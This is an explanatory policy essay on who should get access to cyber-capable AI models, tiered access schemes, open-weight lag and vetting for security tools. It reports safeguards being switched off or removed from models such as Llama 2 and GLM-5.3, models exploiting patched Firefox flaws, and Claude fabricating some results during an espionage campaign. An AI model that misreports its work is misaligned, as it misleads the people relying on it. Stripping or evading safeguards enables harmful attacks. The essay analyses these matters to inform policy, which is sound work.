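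On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the government held back in June, never succeeded.

The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had turned off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models might do for someone who had got past the safeguards and was attacking a company where nobody was watching, not what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. It is still quite relevant to vetted access, because companies use vetting to decide for whom they will relax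 the safeguards.

Real attacks have so far been less impressive. In the mostly unsuccessful espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it made up some of its results, so the hackers had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns up to then had relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Better models may not need those weaknesses, but for now ordinary precautions would stop many attacks.

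Attackers may not need an American model. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which the British institute and its American counterpart tested together. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting an attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

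That gap is a reason to think withholding the closed models still achieves something. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker who can buy only the public versions would get refusals, and might find the weaker Chinese model more useful.

Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each took up only half a byte. But people can rent computers that large, and they don't have to prove their identity to Moonshot or let it read their requests. American officials have considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese models, including trade restrictions, but Axios reported that in August they were far from settling on one.

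## On what terms should individuals have access to advanced AI?

Once a shop has sold a bottle of nitric acid, the buyer can use it for anything, and the shop can't get it back. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse some of a customer's requests while answering others, and it can withdraw the service at any time. AI also has far more lawful uses than acid, let alone a bomb, so withholding a whole model from the public usually deprives people of much more than withholding a few of its functions. People can also share many of the benefits, such as safer software, without each having access to everything the model can do.

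All this depends on the company not publishing the model's files. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer that publishes them can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or retire the model. The safeguards are also easy to remove from a published model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Others have done the same to a closed model through a service that lets customers adjust it, but there the provider can notice and stop them.

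Open weights have advantages that a hosted service can't match, though. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them for years, because no provider can change or discontinue them.

### Which requests may a company refuse?

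In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024), the philosopher Kevin Mills argues that companies should not have unlimited authority over how customers use their products. He accepts built-in limits only to prevent accidental misuse or, if the limits are proportionate, to stop people from violating other people's rights. He expects this policy to allow some misuse, and thinks we have excellent reasons to tolerate it.

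By this standard, a chatbot may steer someone away from mixing two cleaning products that would give off poisonous gas, because the harm would be accidental. It may refuse to help a man track down his former wife. But it shouldn't refuse to argue for one side of a political dispute, or to help an experienced climber plan a dangerous solo climb. The rule is close to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, but it applies to companies as well as to the state and public opinion.

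Companies can object that their refusals are a form of free expression. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that one can reasonably deny that moderation rules express anything. Even if the rules do express something, it follows only that the government may not force a company to drop a refusal. A newspaper may legally reject every letter from its critics, but its readers can still think this unfair. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument about guardrails, which is about what companies ought to do.

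The word "proportionate" does not settle the hardest cases. Tolerating some misuse is sensible for a model that helps a few students cheat or a few scammers write more convincing letters. If a single misuse could start a pandemic, much broader restrictions are proportionate, even ones that also block many honest biologists.

### Access in three tiers

Toh and Jain would narrow access as models become more capable. Their lowest tier, for learning, has deliberately limited models that anyone may download or use anonymously. The middle tier is for research and development, and users of its stronger models may have to register and prove who they are. The top tier has models at or near the frontier and is for vetted organisations and purposes, with full records of who used what.

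An independent testing body would rate each model on four scales: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it (D), and what it is for and how safe it has proved (S). If the scales point to different tiers, the highest one counts:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

So a model of middling ability that works for days without supervision could end up in the top tier.

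The scheme rightly takes the decision away from companies that profit from it. But it assigns whole models to tiers, so it doesn't distinguish Fable from Mythos, which are the same model with different functions available. Read literally, the top tier would take Fable away from nearly everyone without an organisation behind them, although Fable's safeguards already block much of what makes Mythos dangerous. That would be disproportionate, because the safeguards achieve much of the same safety with less restriction.

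A formula near the end of Toh and Jain's paper suggests a better rule. It defines the permitted breadth of access, B, as the widest access that keeps the expected risk R within a limit:

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

Here X runs from 0, when nobody has access, to 1, when anyone can download the model anonymously. K is the strength of the remaining controls. Widening access weakens the controls, but good safeguards strengthen them. A developer could therefore offer a frontier model with effective safeguards to the public as a service, even if publishing its weights would be too risky. The formula doesn't make R easier to estimate, and for the worst misuses the plausible values of p differ by a factor of ten thousand.

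Toh and Jain admit that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands. They also expect that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish strong models anyway.

### Is anyone owed access?

Most people who defend access to AI ask only that nobody be stopped from using it. The right-to-compute laws, for example, restrain governments but don't oblige anyone to supply a computer. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that people are entitled to AI. Their main reason is that companies trained it on texts, images and research that the public produced over decades and centuries. They argue that limiting AI to those who can pay privatises the benefits of public knowledge, whereas public libraries make such knowledge available to everyone. They also worry that people who can afford the best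 AI will overtake people who spent years acquiring a skill.

They worry much more about scarcity than misuse, and they use the word "intergenerational" because they fear that unlimited use would consume energy that later generations need. They imagine 1.47 billion smartphone users each sending 60 requests a second at peak times, or about 88 billion in total, though 60 a second seems a very high guess for one phone. They expect providers to ration AI by price, place and institutional affiliation. Affiliation already matters for safety reasons, since only organisations can get Anthropic's permission for penetration testing.

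The argument from public knowledge supports a claim to some of the benefits, but it doesn't settle what form they should take. People whose work went into the medical literature may have a claim to the cures that AI finds in it, or to a chatbot that explains them, but not to a model that will design a germ. Crowcroft and colleagues write mostly about access to AI's outputs, which a hosted service can provide.

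### People who need their own copy

Other defenders of access think that using someone else's service is not enough. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, argues that openness can give people more agency over AI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand has been building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

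The need for a private copy is greatest under a dictatorship. In the Journal of Democracy essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, and her government might demand them or a spy might steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. A model on her own computer avoids these problems.

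But she needs privacy much more than she needs the strongest model. The activists Gladstein has worked with used AI to write reports, make videos and build websites and apps. A model some way behind the frontier can probably do most of that, though he says models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal assistants activists want. Her case is a strong reason to keep publishing moderately capable models, but a much weaker reason to publish one that can break into a well-defended network, because her need for it is smaller and her government could download it too.

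### Whoever bears the consequences

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) proposes dividing authority between the provider and the customer. The company that makes a frontier model would decide which capabilities to release, because it sees the dangers first. The customer would decide whether the model may take a particular action, such as changing a live computer system or sending data to another firm. Wang argues that the customer knows the circumstances and will have to answer for the result.

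Wang works at a company and recommends his own method of recording such decisions. He is thinking of businesses and public bodies, and his division is sensible for a hospital that lets an AI model order supplies. It suits an individual less well if the tool can harm strangers, because the individual may be unable to pay for the damage. If the people who bear the consequences should decide, those strangers should have a say too.

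A licence is one way to give individuals a say. James Hughes (2007), a sociologist and bioethicist, suggested "licensing superpowers" in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk to an audience interested in superhuman AI. Minds, whether human or machine, would need a licence to use capacities as dangerous as cars or weapons, and capacities comparable to bombs would have to stay under accountable democratic government. He said little about how this would work, and democratic governments can abuse power too. But his comparison with driving usefully implies that individuals could qualify on their own, since people get a driving licence by passing a test, not by working for a transport company.

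### Three applicants for the same tool

Suppose a company has an AI tool that finds flaws in software and can show how an attacker would exploit them. A large bank, an anonymous user and a volunteer who maintains a free program all ask to use it. Applying the test of proportionality means considering the harm, the losses to lawful users, milder measures, compensation and fairness.

Someone who misused the tool could rob thousands of people or shut down a hospital. That is serious, but most victims would recover, so the tool is closer in danger to strong acid than to an engineered germ. Withholding it would also prevent only attacks that criminals couldn't carry out by other means.

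The volunteer probably loses the most if the company refuses. Thousands of businesses, perhaps including the bank, may depend on a program he maintains in the evenings, and an attacker may find its flaws if he doesn't. The bank has a security department and can hire outside testers. The anonymous user could be a bored teenager who loses a hobby, or a journalist in a dictatorship who may lose the chance to learn that her messaging app leaks data.

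The company can give each of the three a different kind of access. It can scan the volunteer's program and send him a list of flaws, much as Claude Security does for businesses, without letting him direct the tool at anything else. He can prove that the program is his by posting a code from the company on the project's official page, which shows more about his need for the tool than a passport would. The company must check the official page, because anyone can copy a free program and call the copy their own. The bank needs more access because it has to test whether an attacker could get through its whole network, but it can limit those tests to systems it owns.

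If the user is anonymous, the company could run the scan and send the results to the app's maintainers. The journalist would get a safer app, and a criminal who requested the same scan would only help to get the app fixed. For advice about her own phone, the journalist could go through an organisation that the company has vetted, which wouldn't have to tell the company her name. Access Now, for instance, already runs a 24-hour security helpline for activists and journalists.

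These limits leave few people badly off. But the volunteer is unpaid, and his repairs protect everyone who uses the program, so the company or the government should pay for his scans.

The remaining issue is fairness, and vetting by institution is weak on it. A company that approves only established organisations will accept the bank and turn the volunteer away. It has some good reasons to prefer the bank, which checks its staff, keeps records and can pay for damage. But the bank may give the tool to 200 people. If each of them is as likely to misuse it as the volunteer is, the bank is about 200 times as likely to be the source of a misuse, and its supervision would have to prevent 99.5% of cases to make it as safe as he is. Some banks may manage that, but the company should ask for evidence instead of assuming it.

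Volunteers are not always harmless either. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful contributor to XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, became one of its maintainers and hid a back door in it. An engineer at Microsoft discovered it almost by accident in March 2024. An identity check might have deterred the impostor, so it is reasonable to check volunteers' identities before giving them anything stronger than a scan of their own code. But much can depend on volunteers. XZ Utils was part of most versions of the Linux operating system, and one unpaid man had been looking after it almost alone.

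### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

A volunteer whom the company rejects by mistake needs a way to get the decision corrected. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas of freedom to advertising and social media algorithms, argues that protecting people's freedom requires giving them ways to hold more powerful parties accountable. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, but reapplying to the same company isn't an appeal.

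If the criteria were published, the volunteer would know in advance what he has to prove. Outsiders could also notice if a rule required a letter from an employer when evidence of his work on the program would do just as well.

Appeals matter because, when very few applicants are dangerous, a check can reject far more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10,000 volunteers apply and ten of them mean harm. If the check catches nine of the ten but also rejects 5% of the honest applicants, it turns away about 500 honest people. If everyone rejected then appeals, reviewers might reinstate 400 of the honest people and, by mistake, one of the criminals. Giving one more criminal access so that 400 honest people can have it is probably worthwhile for a tool that finds flaws in software, but it would be a terrible decision for one that could design a plague.

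Explaining a rejection is harder, because an impostor may learn from a detailed explanation what to change. The company can safely tell an applicant that it couldn't confirm his connection with the program. If it rejected him because his requests looked like preparations for an attack, it could tell him only the general reason and show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

Permissions should expire, as the three-year European licences for explosive precursors do, because people change jobs and thieves take over accounts. Restrictions should also expire, unless the company can show that its tool is still more dangerous than anything people can download. Otherwise a rule meant to last a few months could keep excluding the volunteer long after criminals have an equally capable tool.

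### How long does the lead last?

Criminals may soon have access to advanced cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in September, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is highly capable of building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of the same kind of ability. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so measurements from other sources are useful.

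AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks and on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then compared the model's release date with those of closed models that had done equally well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using an index of hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag for AI in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on an online forum, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

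| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack | just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months |
| Forum analysis, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to public test questions, so the private tests may be more accurate. Barry's figure also qualifies Anthropic's account. If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind when Zhipu released it in August, it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can apparently do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but perhaps not as well. The gap may be shrinking, since AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

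The strongest open-weight models need expensive computers, but that protection doesn't last long either. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough for a good home computer match frontier models' scores on several measures within about a year.

Prices are falling too. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The decline is about 75-fold a year when the ability is new and less than fivefold a year after two years.

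*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If the price fell 13-fold a year, an attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. An organised gang can already afford $1,000, but a bored teenager might find $6 more tempting. This calculation is only illustrative, because Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not hacking. One of their readers also pointed out that a benchmark score leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the results.

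### Futile, or worth a few months?

One conclusion is that withholding access is futile. If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model within a year, restrictions mostly burden people who obey them, such as the volunteer, while criminals use a Chinese model. A ban on open weights would achieve little unless every country with capable developers joined. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

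The other conclusion is that a gap of a few months is useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's partners used their time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had similar models.

For software, the second conclusion is better, provided that defenders use the time well. The attacks that Ament and colleagues describe exploited flaws that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had repaired in its published code before it shipped the repairs to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the repairs. So a repair can help attackers until users receive the update, and maintainers have to find flaws early and send out repairs quickly. A scheme that gives the tool to banks but not to volunteer maintainers wastes some of the time it gains, because banks can't issue official updates to the volunteers' programs.

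A delay of a few months helps much less against engineered germs, because protecting people from disease takes far longer than updating software. AISI warns that its measurements cover only hacking, so the lag in biology might be longer or shorter. A hosted service can keep refusing dangerous biology requests for years, but that helps only until someone publishes a model that will answer them. Developers who want to publish a model's weights can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards unlocks less. They can also test before release how easily someone could train the missing knowledge back in. If it is easy, they should not publish the weights, because they can't withdraw them later.
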